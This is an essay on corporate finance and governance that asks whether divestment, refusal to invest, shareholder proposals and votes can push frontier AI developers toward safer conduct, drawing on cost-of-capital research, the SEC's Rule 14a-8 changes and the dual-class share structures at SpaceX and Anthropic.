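The financial argument for divestment depends on the cost of capital, the return that investors demand before they will fund a company. Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001), in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*, modelled what happens when some investors refuse to own polluting companies. Their argument has five steps:

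1. Some investors refuse to hold polluters' shares.
2. The remaining investors have to hold all of those shares between them, so each carries more of the polluters' risk.
3. They accept the extra risk only if the shares are cheaper.
4. A lower share price means a polluter must give up more of itself for every dollar it raises, so its cost of capital goes up.
5. If that extra cost exceeds the cost of cleaning up, the polluter cleans up, and the investors who had refused its shares come back.

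The size of the effect depends mainly on the second and third steps. An investor who already owns a lot of one company will want a discount before buying more, because a single accident could do more damage to the portfolio. But an investor who can sell a very similar holding to make room needs hardly any discount.

Many investors also have to take part. With realistic inputs, Heinkel and colleagues found that green investors would have to make up more than 20% of the market before any polluter would reform. Green investors held at most 10% of invested funds at the time.

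The fifth step requires investors who are willing to invest again. An investor who would never own shares in a frontier developer, no matter how carefully it behaved, can raise its cost of capital but gives it no financial reason to become more careful.

### Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate

The most influential estimate, from Berk and van Binsbergen's *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2025), is that divestment at current levels changes companies' cost of capital by only 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points). A company that had to offer investors 10% a year would now have to offer 10.0044%.

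Their formula, which Berk and van Binsbergen (2023) set out in an earlier presentation, gives the gap that divestment opens between the cost of capital of "dirty" companies and that of "clean" ones:

Change in the gap ≈ MRP × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

- **MRP** is the market risk premium, the extra yearly return that investors expect from shares over a risk-free investment. They used 6%.
- **V** is the dirty companies' share of the stock market's total value, which was 27%.
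- **γ** is the fraction of investors' wealth that belongs to people who refuse to hold dirty shares. They used 2%, based on the share of mutual fund money in funds with environmental and social goals.
- **ρ** is the correlation between the returns on dirty and clean shares, which was 0.93. A correlation of 1 would mean that they always moved together.

The term γ/(1 − γ) is the wealth that has left for every dollar that remains. At γ = 2%, it is about two cents, so the remaining investors have little extra to absorb. The last term, 1 − ρ², is the part of the dirty shares' risk that an investor could not get by holding clean shares instead. It is about 0.14, which makes the two close substitutes, so investors will swap one for the other at almost the same price.

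The effect grows slowly until a large majority of investors takes part:

| Share of wealth that refuses dirty shares | Change in the cost-of-capital gap |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.44 basis points |
| 33% | 10.6 basis points |
| 50% | about 22 basis points |
| 82% | about 100 basis points |

Berk and van Binsbergen calculated the figures for 2% and 33%. The 33% share is an estimate from industry groups that represent impact investors. The other figures come from putting larger shares into the same formula. The effect reaches a full percentage point when divesting investors hold about 82% of all investors' wealth, which fits their conclusion that divestment needs more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

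A campaign against AI developers would target far fewer companies, which would make the effect smaller, but those companies might be harder to replace in a portfolio, which would make it larger. The formula above assumes that dirty shares are about as volatile as the whole market. If they are more volatile, the full version multiplies the result by the square of the ratio of their volatility to the market's.

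Suppose the targeted developers make up 2% of the market, have a correlation of 0.6 with other shares and are three times as volatile as the market. These assumptions generously favor a large effect from divestment. If a third of investors refused to own the developers' shares, their cost of capital would rise by about 34 basis points. On the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026, that would be about $415 million a year.

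Delaying the next model would cost the imaginary developer $4 billion in sales. A penalty of $415 million a year is about a tenth of that, so it would change the decision only if management expected the boycott to last for years and to end once the company behaved better. If 2% of investors took part, the penalty would be about $17 million a year.

Berk and van Binsbergen also checked their prediction against prices, using changes to the FTSE4Good US index between 2002 and 2021. The index lists companies that meet certain social and environmental standards, and the largest social index fund buys their shares. The share prices of companies added to the index rose by about 0.24%, too little to distinguish from chance.

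Other economists disagree about how much investors have already achieved. *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2024) cites nine recent papers suggesting that climate-minded investors have changed companies' cost of capital, but calls that conclusion contentious.

### The boycott of South Africa

The campaign against apartheid is the most famous case of divestment. In the 1970s and 1980s, universities, churches and American states and cities sold shares in companies that did business in South Africa. *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999) examined how prices responded when legislators or shareholders put new pressure on companies, and when companies announced they were leaving the country. It found little discernible effect on the value of banks and companies with South African operations, or on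 South Africa's own financial markets.

They attributed this to how little business most of these companies did in South Africa. That limits what the study can show about AI. A company with 1% of its sales in South Africa could leave at little cost, so campaigners might persuade it to go without moving its share price. Anthropic could not give up frontier AI at so little cost, because it has almost no other business. A study of share prices would also miss any effect the boycott had on voters and politicians.

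Banks that refused to renew loans to South Africa did more visible damage than investors who sold shares. In mid-1985, Chase Manhattan stopped renewing short-term loans to South African borrowers, and other banks followed. By September, the government had suspended repayments on much of the country's foreign debt. The banks were responding partly to campaigners at home, but they were also worried about unrest and about getting their money back. A borrower that must renew its loans every few months is more vulnerable to such a refusal than a company with permanent shareholders.

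### When expensive capital makes a company behave worse

If divestment did raise a company's cost of capital substantially, the company might cut corners to get money sooner. Hartzmark and Shue (2026) found that when capital becomes more expensive, high-emission companies pollute more per unit of output, while low-emission companies barely change.

A higher cost of capital can lead a company to choose dirty projects over cleaner ones that take longer to pay off. A project that pays C next year, with payments growing at a rate g each year after that, is worth C/(r − g) today, where r is the company's cost of capital. Suppose r is 10%. A dirty project that pays $10 million every year is worth $100 million. A cleaner project that pays $5 million next year, growing by 5% a year, is also worth $100 million. If the cost of capital rises to 11%, the dirty project's value falls to about $91 million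 and the cleaner one's to about $83 million. The company now prefers the dirty project, although the payments from both are unchanged.

To test this, Hartzmark and Shue used emissions data from 2002 to 2020 and sorted companies into five groups by emissions per dollar of revenue. The dirtiest group emitted 261 times as much as the cleanest. They looked at how companies' emissions changed after their finances improved or worsened. When a high-emission company's shares returned 10%, its emissions over the next year fell by about 8 tonnes per million dollars of revenue. They found a similar pattern when they used the returns of other companies in the same industry, which one company's pollution decisions are unlikely to affect.

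They estimated that a one-percentage-point rise in the cost of capital increases emissions by 6.2 tonnes per million dollars of sales, as The Evidence-Based Investor reported. That is more than the average low-emission company emits per million dollars of sales, about 5 tonnes. But the average high-emission company emits roughly 1,300 tonnes, so the increase would add only about half of one percent to its emissions.

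That increase also requires a change of a full percentage point, more than 200 times the change that Berk and van Binsbergen think divestment causes. If they are right, ordinary divestment is too weak to do much harm in this way either.

AI developers face a similar choice between early income and slower, safer work. Investigating an escaped agent for three months costs money now but may prevent an accident years later. A developer short of capital would have more reason to skip the investigation. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI companies respond this way, and their caution is much harder to measure than emissions.

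The result also depends on the investor's goal. Hartzmark and Shue acknowledge that a large enough rise in the cost of capital will shrink a polluter and reduce its total emissions, even if it pollutes more per dollar. Similarly, someone who thinks frontier AI is dangerous however carefully it is developed might welcome a developer that trains fewer models less carefully, but someone who mainly wants developers to test their models properly should worry about making them poorer.

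### Selling compared with voting

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares selling shares with voting them in a model where a company can pay a fixed cost to avoid causing harm. Avoiding the harm is worthwhile for society whenever the harm would exceed the cost. Each investor gives some weight, possibly very little, to other people's welfare.

In the model, voting works even if shareholders care only slightly about others. Suppose that delaying the imaginary developer's AI model costs $4 billion and prevents $10 billion of harm. A shareholder who owns a millionth of the company loses $4,000 from the delay. If they value other people's welfare at 1% of their own, the $6 billion net benefit counts as $60 million, so they vote to delay. If a majority of shareholders vote this way, the company delays.

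Selling requires much stronger concern from investors. The seller gives up an investment for a small effect on the price, and selfish buyers partly cancel that effect by buying more. In the model, nobody divests unless the most concerned investors are willing to bear most of the clean-up cost themselves. Berk and van Binsbergen also point out that when the shareholders most worried about a company's behaviour sell, they can leave it in the hands of people who care less.

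Broccardo and colleagues concluded that exit works better than voting when a company's investors are mostly selfish, because a vote then achieves nothing. Even so, exit usually doesn't produce the best outcome. Their case for voting also assumes that the vote is binding and that everyone knows how large the harm is. Neither assumption holds at SpaceX or Anthropic, where insiders can outvote the public and people disagree about the size of the danger.

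### Rewarding improvement

An investor could also use the prospect of buying or selling shares to encourage companies to reform. Excluding a whole industry treats a company that reforms the same as one that doesn't. In *Socially Responsible Divestment*, the economists Alex Edmans, Doron Levit and Jan Schneemeier suggested that responsible investors might do better to hold less of a harmful industry overall but keep shares in the companies that behave best.

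The promise works only if the company believes it. In a revised version of the work, Edmans and colleagues assumed that the investor cannot commit to future trades, and found that companies reform only when the investor's social concerns are moderate. For example, a fund that considers all frontier AI development reckless might promise to buy shares in any developer that delays a dangerous model. Once a developer has delayed, the fund would still rather not invest, so the developer has little reason to trust the promise. A fund that hardly cares about safety would buy the shares anyway, so its promise gives the developer little reason to delay. Rewarding a company also helps it grow, which may increase the total harm.

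*Tilting the wrong firms* (Bams and van der Kroft, 2026) is the most direct recent reply to the sceptics. It argues that earlier research looked at investors who buy companies that are already clean, whereas many responsible investors favour companies that are trying to improve. The study used data on 9,130 listed companies in 77 countries from 2003 to 2022, and scored companies' stated aims separately from their actual results. When a company's aims became more ambitious by one standard deviation, responsible investors increased their holdings by 4.54%, but they did not respond to changes in results.

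Among companies in transition, a similarly large increase in responsible ownership was associated with a cost of equity that was 27.3 basis points lower. That difference is more than 60 times Berk and van Binsbergen's figure for divestment. These companies then set more ambitious goals and produced more patents for reducing climate damage. The cost of capital did not fall for companies that were already clean.

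Bams and van der Kroft compared each company with itself over time and used ownership from earlier periods, which rules out some alternative explanations. But investors may still have picked companies that were going to improve anyway. Bams and van der Kroft also counted every signatory of the United Nations' Principles for Responsible Investment as a responsible investor, even though signing is easy.

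In AI, the equivalent would be a fund that bought more shares in a developer after the developer published a stronger safety framework. The lag between aims and results could be a serious problem. Bams and van der Kroft traced some improvements to aims that companies had adopted up to 15 years earlier. An AI developer would replace its models many times in that period.

### Refusing to fund a private developer

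All of this research concerns listed companies. At a private developer, outsiders have few shares to sell, but investors can refuse to put in money at each funding round. Refusing ought to be a stronger form of exit than selling shares, because it withholds money from the company directly.

OpenAI raised $122 billion in a March 2026 round at a valuation of $852 billion. If a fund invited to contribute $1 billion had refused over safety concerns and nobody had replaced it, OpenAI would have raised 0.8% less. More likely, another investor would have taken its place. Berk and van Binsbergen expect that refusing to fund a profitable project generally achieves little, because plenty of other investors want the profit. They think investors do more good by funding worthwhile projects that would otherwise lose money, since nobody else would pay for those.

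A few investors were much harder to replace. Amazon committed up to $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank committed $30 billion each. Without Amazon, the round would have been about 41% smaller, and few institutions could have replaced that money. But Amazon and Nvidia also sell OpenAI computing capacity or chips, so they had commercial reasons to invest.

Widespread refusals to invest could also lower the price of a developer's shares. OpenAI sold about 14.3% of the company to raise $122 billion. If its valuation before the new money came in had been 10% lower, it would have had to sell about 15.7% to raise the same amount. Its existing owners would have been poorer, but it would still have had the full $122 billion to spend on training models.

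Price effects may be larger in private markets than Berk and van Binsbergen's formula implies for public ones. Private developers have fewer potential investors, many of whom already have a lot of money in AI and can't easily swap one frontier developer's shares for another's. Under these conditions, the remaining investors would demand a real discount. Broccardo and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that exit had little lasting effect on listed share prices but could affect valuations and the cost of capital for other kinds of investment.

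Few investors can use this stronger lever, because a private company chooses who can invest. A pension fund can't turn down OpenAI, for example, if OpenAI never offered it shares. Many pension funds invest in private developers through venture funds, which typically lock up their money for about ten years. A pension fund that objects to one company can decline to join the venture manager's next fund, but it usually can't make the manager sell its stake in that company.

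A refusal to invest hurts a developer more the sooner it needs money. OpenAI is losing money, so it needs investors to keep funding it. Anthropic's operations were bringing in cash even before its listing added to its reserves, so it can now probably ignore reluctant investors for longer than OpenAI can. One would expect the opposite if going public made a developer more vulnerable to investors selling their shares.

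### The sale of FTX's shares in Anthropic

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange and one of Anthropic's largest early investors, put about $500 million into the company before collapsing in November 2022. FTX's bankruptcy estate then held nearly 8% of Anthropic, which was still private, and had to sell the entire stake to raise cash for customers and other creditors.

A bankruptcy court approved the estate's plan to sell in February 2024. The next month, the estate arranged to sell about two thirds of the stake for $884 million. The largest buyer, at around $500 million, was an investment company linked to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. Within about three months, the estate sold the rest for roughly $450 million.

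The court's job was to protect FTX's creditors, so it had no reason to consider whether a foreign government's fund should own part of a frontier developer. But CNBC reported at the time that Anthropic's founders could object to buyers and that the company had ruled out Saudi Arabian money on national security grounds. The public had no say. It learned who the buyers were mainly because bankruptcy filings are public, and might not have found out in an ordinary private sale.

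The episode also shows that a company may suffer little when a large investor leaves. Anthropic neither gained nor lost money from the sale, and FTX's shares carried no votes, so the buyers got no control. The estate had nearly 8% of the company to sell, yet it received about $30 a share both times. The estate, by contrast, gave up a large gain, because those prices valued Anthropic at roughly $17 billion, compared with $965 billion two years later.

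### Whether harmful activity moves to private owners

Pressure on listed companies might only move harmful work out of public view. In *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025) studied 888 sales of polluting industrial plants between 2000 and 2020. Companies under more environmental pressure were more likely to sell such plants. The buyers were 5.5 percentage points more likely than the sellers to be private, and less likely to have an environmental rating.

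Pollution at the plants that were sold followed the same course as at plants that weren't, and the buyers' and sellers' combined pollution did not fall. Even so, the sellers' environmental ratings rose sharply, and they were less likely to face action from the US environmental regulator. Many sellers kept access to the plants' output because the buyers were their suppliers, customers or joint-venture partners.

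These findings support the suspicion that private ownership hides harm from outsiders. But they don't show that private owners cause more harm, since the plants didn't pollute more after the sale than comparable plants that weren't sold.

Using greenhouse gas data from 2007 to 2016, Shive and Forster (2019) found in *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* that independent private companies were less likely than public ones to pollute or to incur penalties from the environmental regulator. Private companies with financial sponsors, such as private equity funds, did no better or worse than public ones. Among public companies, those with more mutual fund ownership and larger boards had lower emissions. Outside oversight may therefore help somewhat among public companies, even though being listed does not in itself make a company cleaner.

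Some evidence suggests that private companies respond less to financial pressure than listed ones. *Carbon Firm Devaluation and Green Actions* (Choi, Gao and colleagues, 2024) measured how much less investors would pay for high-emission companies than for low-emission ones. Listed high emitters under pressure from this gap cut emissions, developed more green technology and shrank their operations. Private high emitters showed no similar trends. The price gap is a broader pressure than divestment because it reflects expected climate laws as well as investors' morals, but the result is among the best evidence that a company can escape some financial pressure by staying private.

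OpenAI depends on outside investors, so it resembles the sponsor-backed companies in Shive and Forster's data more than the independent ones. On that basis, we would expect it to behave no differently from a listed rival. The comparison is loose, though, because AI developers race to build more powerful models every few months, and power plant owners don't face similar pressure.

Frontier AI could also move into private hands in ways the plant studies would miss. A listed company can fund a private laboratory and buy its models, or researchers can leave to start their own private company. No frontier developer is publicly known to have sold its riskiest work to a private owner to escape shareholder pressure. Musk moved xAI the other way in 2026, into a company that was about to list.

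### Why index funds can't leave

Many people own shares through index funds, which promise to match an index such as the S&P 500 or the Nasdaq-100. A fund that sold one company on moral grounds would break that promise, which is the reason investors chose the fund. Its managers can still influence the company by voting the shares they hold. Savers can leave the fund, but to avoid one company they would have to sell their stake in every other company in it.

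Index funds can also work against divestment. When a large company joins an index, funds that track the index have to buy its shares at the market price. If concerned investors sell at the same time, they have ready buyers in those funds.

Until 2026, a very large company that had just gone public usually had to wait to join the main American stock indexes. The S&P 500 traditionally required a year of trading and recent profits, which would have kept out SpaceX and Anthropic because both had recent losses. Nasdaq then introduced a fast-entry rule for the Nasdaq-100, which covers the largest non-financial companies on its exchange. A newly listed company big enough to rank near the top of the index can now join after 15 trading days instead of waiting at least three months.

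SpaceX began trading on 12 June, so its 15 trading days end in early July. Anthropic began on 19 November, so its 15 days end around 10 December. By early December, the rule could therefore have brought SpaceX into the index, but not yet Anthropic. The rule also gives sceptical investors less time to watch how a new company behaves before ordinary savers become part-owners through their retirement accounts.

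Anyone who owns an S&P 500 fund has a small financial interest in OpenAI, because the fund holds shares in Microsoft, which has a large stake in OpenAI. They can't sell that interest on its own or refuse to fund OpenAI's next round.

### Campaigns against AI developers

No organised campaign comparable to those against South Africa or fossil fuels appears to be asking investors to divest from frontier developers over AI safety. Groups that want to slow AI development have concentrated on legislation and protests. The QuitGPT campaign, a customer boycott that began in early 2026, asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions.

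Some investors have sold shares in other AI companies for ethical reasons. In 2024, the Norwegian asset manager Storebrand sold its roughly $24 million stake in Palantir, an American data analysis company, because of concerns about its work for Israel in the occupied Palestinian territories. Palantir's share price rose several-fold over the following year. Storebrand's stake was far too small to affect the price, so this case is weak evidence of what a larger campaign could do.

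Until 2026, a divestment campaign would have had few suitable targets in America, because frontier AI was only a small part of what the listed developers did. Now that Anthropic is listed, a campaign could ask pension funds to sell its shares, but it could not ask most of them to sell shares in OpenAI, which is still private. If the campaign made Anthropic's capital more expensive, it might help a private rival whose safety practices were no better.

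## Votes, shareholder proposals and founder control

Shareholders who keep their shares can press a company to change, including by voting. In theory, voting can work better than selling, but only if the result is binding. At listed American companies, most shareholder votes on social questions are only advisory.

### How shareholders use their votes

Listed American companies hold an annual meeting at which shareholders elect directors. Most shareholders vote in advance by proxy, which means telling someone who will attend, usually a manager, how to cast their votes.

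The simplest way for shareholders to object is to vote against a director. At most large companies, a director who runs unopposed and loses has to offer to resign, but the board can refuse. Replacing directors takes a rival slate and an expensive campaign. In 2021, a small fund called Engine No. 1 won three of the twelve seats on ExxonMobil's board after criticising the company's climate strategy. The fund owned about 0.02% of the shares and won because large index fund managers backed some of its candidates.

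A shareholder proposal is cheaper. SEC Rule 14a-8 makes a listed company print a qualifying proposal in its proxy statement and put it to a vote. To qualify, a shareholder must have owned one of the following:

- $2,000 of shares for three years
- $15,000 of shares for two years
- $25,000 of shares for one year

Because of these periods, nobody who first bought Anthropic shares in the public offering can use the rule before November 2027, which will probably be too late for the company's first annual meeting.

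Nearly all shareholder proposals are nonbinding requests, because state law leaves the running of a company to its board. A board can ignore a proposal that wins 90% of the vote, though it may then face a campaign against its directors. *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* (Attanayake, 2026) reported that companies can still feel pressure to take proposals seriously.

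The rule also lets companies leave out proposals about "ordinary business", such as which products to sell. The imaginary developer might be able to leave out a proposal asking it to delay its next model by three months. A proposal asking for a report on how the company contains its AI agents would have a better chance of reaching a vote.

Even then, a proposal generally has to reach the company about five months before the annual meeting. A shareholder who heard about the escaped agent the day after the deadline would wait about 17 months for a vote, and the company would have released the model long before that. Proposals are better suited to changing a standing policy than to stopping a particular release.

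Private talks are faster. A large shareholder can call the company's chair, ask for a change and hint that it will vote against directors if nothing happens. In February 2025, SEC staff warned that an investor with more than 5% of a company may have to file much more detailed reports about its holdings and plans if it ties its vote to a specific demand. BlackRock and Vanguard, the two largest index fund managers, briefly stopped meeting companies while they studied the guidance. They still talk to companies, but now have a reason to avoid the threats that make such talks effective.

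### Why outsiders have no vote at a private developer

The imaginary private developer's shareholders are its employees, forty funds and its cloud supplier. They may all have votes under state law or their contracts, but the public can't join them by buying a share. The SEC's proxy rules don't apply to the company, so a shareholder can't use Rule 14a-8 to put a proposal to the others.

A pension fund with money in one of the forty funds has no vote at the developer, because that fund's manager votes the shares. The pension fund can call the manager, but it may not learn how the manager voted, or even that a vote took place.

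### How a proposal can win most outside votes and fail

Suppose the imaginary listed developer has a billion shares. Its founder owns 150 million, and the public owns 850 million. After an incident like the escaped agent, a pension fund proposes that the board publish a yearly report on containment failures. Public shareholders vote 680 million shares, and 70% of those shares, or 476 million, support the proposal. The founder opposes it.

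With one vote per share, the proposal passes:

476 million ÷ (680 million + 150 million) = 57%

Now give each of the founder's shares ten votes, as many technology companies do. The founder casts 1.5 billion votes, and the same proposal fails badly:

476 million ÷ (680 million + 1,500 million) = 22%

The company can report that 78% of votes went against the proposal, although most outside shareholders wanted it. To estimate outside support from a published result, divide the support by the share of votes that insiders did not hold:

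Outside support ≈ support as a share of all votes ÷ (1 − insiders' share of all votes)

Founders usually cast a larger share of the votes at a meeting than they hold on paper, because they nearly always vote and many other shareholders don't.

Meta has kept its multi-class shares even though shareholders have repeatedly proposed ending them. The proposals have won roughly a quarter of all votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes, so well over half of the other votes must have supported the proposals.

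### AI proposals at large technology companies

Shareholders began filing many proposals about generative AI after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The best known came from the AFL-CIO, an American trade union federation; Arjuna Capital, an investment firm that often files proposals on social issues; and the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative campaign group.

| Company and meeting | What the proposal asked for | Share of all votes | Estimated share excluding founders |
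|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | A report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | 21% | About the same |
| Apple, February 2024 | A report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 37.5% | About the same |
| Amazon, May 2024 | A board committee on AI and human rights | About 10% | About 11% |
| Meta, May 2024 | A report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | About 17% | Over 40% |
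| Alphabet, June 2024 | A report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | About 18% | Over 35% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | A report on how it obtains training data | About 36% | About the same |

The Meta and Alphabet results look weak only because they include the founders' votes. Outside shareholders at both companies supported a misinformation report considerably more than Microsoft's shareholders had a few months earlier, perhaps because Meta and Alphabet own the platforms where misinformation spreads.

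None of the six proposals passed, and it is hard to credit any of them with changing company policy. Microsoft published its first annual report on responsible AI in May 2024, five months after the misinformation vote, but it had promised the White House that report in July 2023, before the vote.

Investors more plausibly had some influence on Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military. In mid-2025, more than 60 shareholders filed a proposal to find out whether Microsoft's human rights checks on its customers worked. That September, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit. The Guardian had reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, and Microsoft employees were protesting, so the proposal was one pressure among several. Shareholders rejected the proposal in December.

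All these proposals asked for reports, committees or reviews, and none asked a company to delay a model or meet a safety standard before releasing one. The ordinary-business exclusion explains some of this, and so does the need to win votes from fund managers who mainly care about returns. A report could still be useful, but even a winning vote would have had at most an indirect effect on whether a company released a dangerous model.

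Proposals can change companies when investors keep filing them. *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026) gives the example of proxy access, which lets long-standing shareholders put their own candidates for director on the company's ballot. It spread from six companies to about 800. McRitchie, a shareholder activist who defends the proposal rule, also cites research linking passing a governance proposal to a 1.3% rise in the share price. Both examples concern shareholders' own rights, on which investors agree more easily than on AI safety, and proxy access took years to spread.

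### The SEC's retreat from shareholder proposals

Until late 2025, a company that wanted to leave out a shareholder proposal usually asked SEC staff whether they would object. In January 2024, for example, the staff refused to let Apple exclude the AFL-CIO's AI proposal as ordinary business, and the proposal later received more than a third of the vote.

In November 2025, the staff stopped answering most such requests. Companies now decide for themselves whether they have good grounds to exclude a proposal, and a shareholder who disagrees has to go to court. A large pension fund can afford to sue, but someone with $25,000 of shares probably can't, and would risk legal bills larger than the investment to get an advisory vote.

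On 16 September 2026, the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8 and leaving shareholder proposals to state law and companies' own governing documents (*Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)*, 2026). It argued that the rule goes beyond the powers Congress gave the agency, may have discouraged states from writing their own rules, and requires the agency to judge questions of state law.

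This argument has some merit. Most corporate law is state law, and a shareholder with a tiny stake can use the rule to spend other shareholders' money on a cause they don't share. But the sums are small. The SEC estimates that abolishing the rule would save companies about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per proposal, which is negligible for a company the size of Alphabet. McRitchie complains that the estimate doesn't include a dollar value for the rule's benefits.

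If the rule ended, no existing state law would require boards to publish shareholders' proposals in company documents, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*. Boards can often change company bylaws without a shareholder vote, so in practice management would decide whether to allow proposals. Webb and Gambetta (2026), in *SEC shareholder proposal changes*, reported fears of a "race to bottom" as states compete to attract companies.

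Two accompanying changes would make campaigning harder:

- **Votes on omitted proposals.** A shareholder could still raise a proposal at the meeting itself where state law allows it, but most votes arrive by proxy beforehand. Under the SEC's plan, management could cast those proxies as it liked on a proposal missing from its ballot, unless the shareholder had ticked a box to forbid it. McRitchie objects that silence would count as consent. The SEC presents the box as a new form of control for shareholders.
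- **Public appeals to other shareholders.** Investors with more than $5 million of a company's shares currently have to file a notice with the SEC when they urge others in writing to vote a certain way without collecting proxies themselves. Smaller investors used to file one voluntarily as a cheap way to get an argument in front of everyone, but SEC staff said in January 2026 that they would object to voluntary filings from holders below that threshold. The SEC now wants to abolish the notices altogether.

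Public comments closed on 20 November 2026. McRitchie expects a final vote could come before the 2027 season of annual meetings, and wants Congress to intervene. Webb and Gambetta reported that lawsuits could also delay the change. In early December, Rule 14a-8 was still in force, but SEC staff no longer resolved disputes over shareholder proposals, a service that had made the rule inexpensive to use.

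### Texas and the proxy advisers

A 2025 Texas law is an example of what a state might put in the rule's place. It lets listed companies based in Texas require anyone who makes a proposal to have owned at least $1 million of shares, or 3% of the voting shares, for six months. The proposer must also ask for support from holders of at least 67% of the votes.

The $1 million requirement mainly excludes individuals and small campaign groups, because a pension fund would easily own that much stock in a trillion-dollar company. The 67% condition is a bigger obstacle for large investors, because they would have to pay for their own campaign instead of using the company's proxy statement. It is unclear whether a Texas company can use these limits against a proposal that satisfies the SEC's Rule 14a-8, but that uncertainty would disappear if the SEC abolished the rule.

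Shareholders who do get a proposal onto the ballot may have less help winning votes. Many fund managers vote at thousands of companies and rely on two advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, to analyse the questions and recommend how to vote. A favourable recommendation can add many percentage points to a proposal's support.

Politicians and company executives accuse the two firms of having too much power and of promoting social causes. In 2025, Texas passed a law requiring them to issue warnings when their advice rests on anything other than shareholders' financial interests. A federal judge blocked the law's use against them that August while they challenged it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the SEC to review its rules on proxy advisers. The next month, JPMorgan's asset management arm said it would stop using outside advisers for American votes.

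Glass Lewis decided in 2025 to drop its standard recommendations from 2027 and help clients apply their own policies instead. Investors who care about AI safety could then ask for advice that reflects that concern. But a small campaign could no longer win over many funds at once by persuading one advisory firm.

### SpaceX and Elon Musk's votes

SpaceX sold the public Class A shares with one vote each. Musk and a few other insiders hold Class B shares with ten votes each (Grice, 2026, *‘Novel and extreme’*). Someone whose Class B shares made up one eleventh of a company, about 9%, would have half the votes if all the other shares were Class A. Musk owns far more than that and has 82.4% of the votes, so he can elect directors or defeat a proposal even if every other shareholder votes against him.

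Large investors complained about SpaceX's governance before the listing. Public pension funds in New York and California called the structure "novel and extreme", and the Danish fund AkademikerPension refused to invest, citing a "catastrophic governance structure" and the price. Grice reported that pension funds thought the board too close to Musk to protect other shareholders, worried about deals between SpaceX and his other companies, and disliked SpaceX's choice to be a Texas corporation. Law360's *Activist Warns SpaceX Investors Over Valuation, Governance* reported a similar warning from SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds.

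SpaceX went ahead with the listing anyway. The objectors' only real choice was whether to buy, and enough other investors wanted the shares that their refusal did not hurt the listing.

If SpaceX adopts the Texas thresholds, nobody will be able to reach holders of 67% of the votes without asking Musk for support, because everyone else combined holds 17.6%.

The complaints were also mostly about money and fairness to minority shareholders. In *SpaceX's investors are giving up control to buy into Musk's vision*, Sulaeman (2026) came closer to the public's interests, arguing that xAI's rapid building of gas-powered data centres shifts environmental harm onto other people, while shareholders have very little power over the risks. He didn't discuss whether xAI can control its models. Pension funds with more votes might have been much readier to stop a bad deal between two of Musk's companies than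 to delay a version of Grok, xAI's model.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic split money and votes more thoroughly than SpaceX did. It has five classes of shares, three of which carry no claim on profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, making up 49.9% of the general vote |
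| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
| F | A company belonging to seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote, from a single share |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects most of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

The general vote covers ordinary shareholder business, including shareholder proposals and the election of three of the seven directors. The trust elects the other four, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

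The seven founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F share, so any four of them control it, as *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) pointed out. Selling more shares to the public doesn't reduce the 50.1%. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, Lichtenberg reported, and together these make up a little under a tenth of the company. Because Amazon, Google and others hold so many non-voting shares, the founders' Class A shares probably give them about seven more percentage points of the general vote. If every other Class A holder voted against the founders, the founders would still win by roughly 57 to 43.

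Zinner reported that Amazon and Google, among the largest outside shareholders, owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic after the offering, with no votes on general matters. If they sell to unrelated buyers, the shares convert to Class A and gain votes, but the new owners only share the same 49.9% of the vote with other Class A holders.

A public shareholder can still vote, attend the annual meeting and, as long as Rule 14a-8 remains in force, eventually file a proposal. Delaware law generally gives Class A holders a separate vote on charter changes that would harm their class in particular. That vote protects them against unfair treatment by the founders but gives them no say over when Anthropic releases a model.

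Public shareholders' votes could become decisive in two situations. First, if the founders can't reach a majority on how to vote, the Class F share follows the split among Class A votes. Public shareholders might then settle the founders' dispute, which could well be about safety. Second, the Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Class A holders would then control the general vote but still elect only three of the seven directors.

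As a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, Anthropic can also skip some requirements for independent directors that apply to other listed companies. Its founder control has no expiry date, though large investors often ask for such control to end after a fixed period, such as seven years, so that it doesn't outlast the reasons for granting it.

### The case for founder control

Anthropic told investors that its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", Wise reported. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* gave a plainer reason for the supervoting plan, which people familiar with it said was meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure.

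That pressure could easily favour speed, because shareholders would lose money from a delay while most of the benefit went to other people. Founders who can't be outvoted can accept that loss. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and the Class F share lets them give away their shares without handing control to whoever ends up with them. Once they have given the money away, they will have less to gain from releasing a model early.

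Supporters can also point to financial results. Lichtenberg cited figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class fell behind by 2.4 points. But founders can demand extra votes most easily when investors are desperate to buy, so the companies with several classes may simply have been stronger. The figures also measure returns, not whether the founders made careful decisions.

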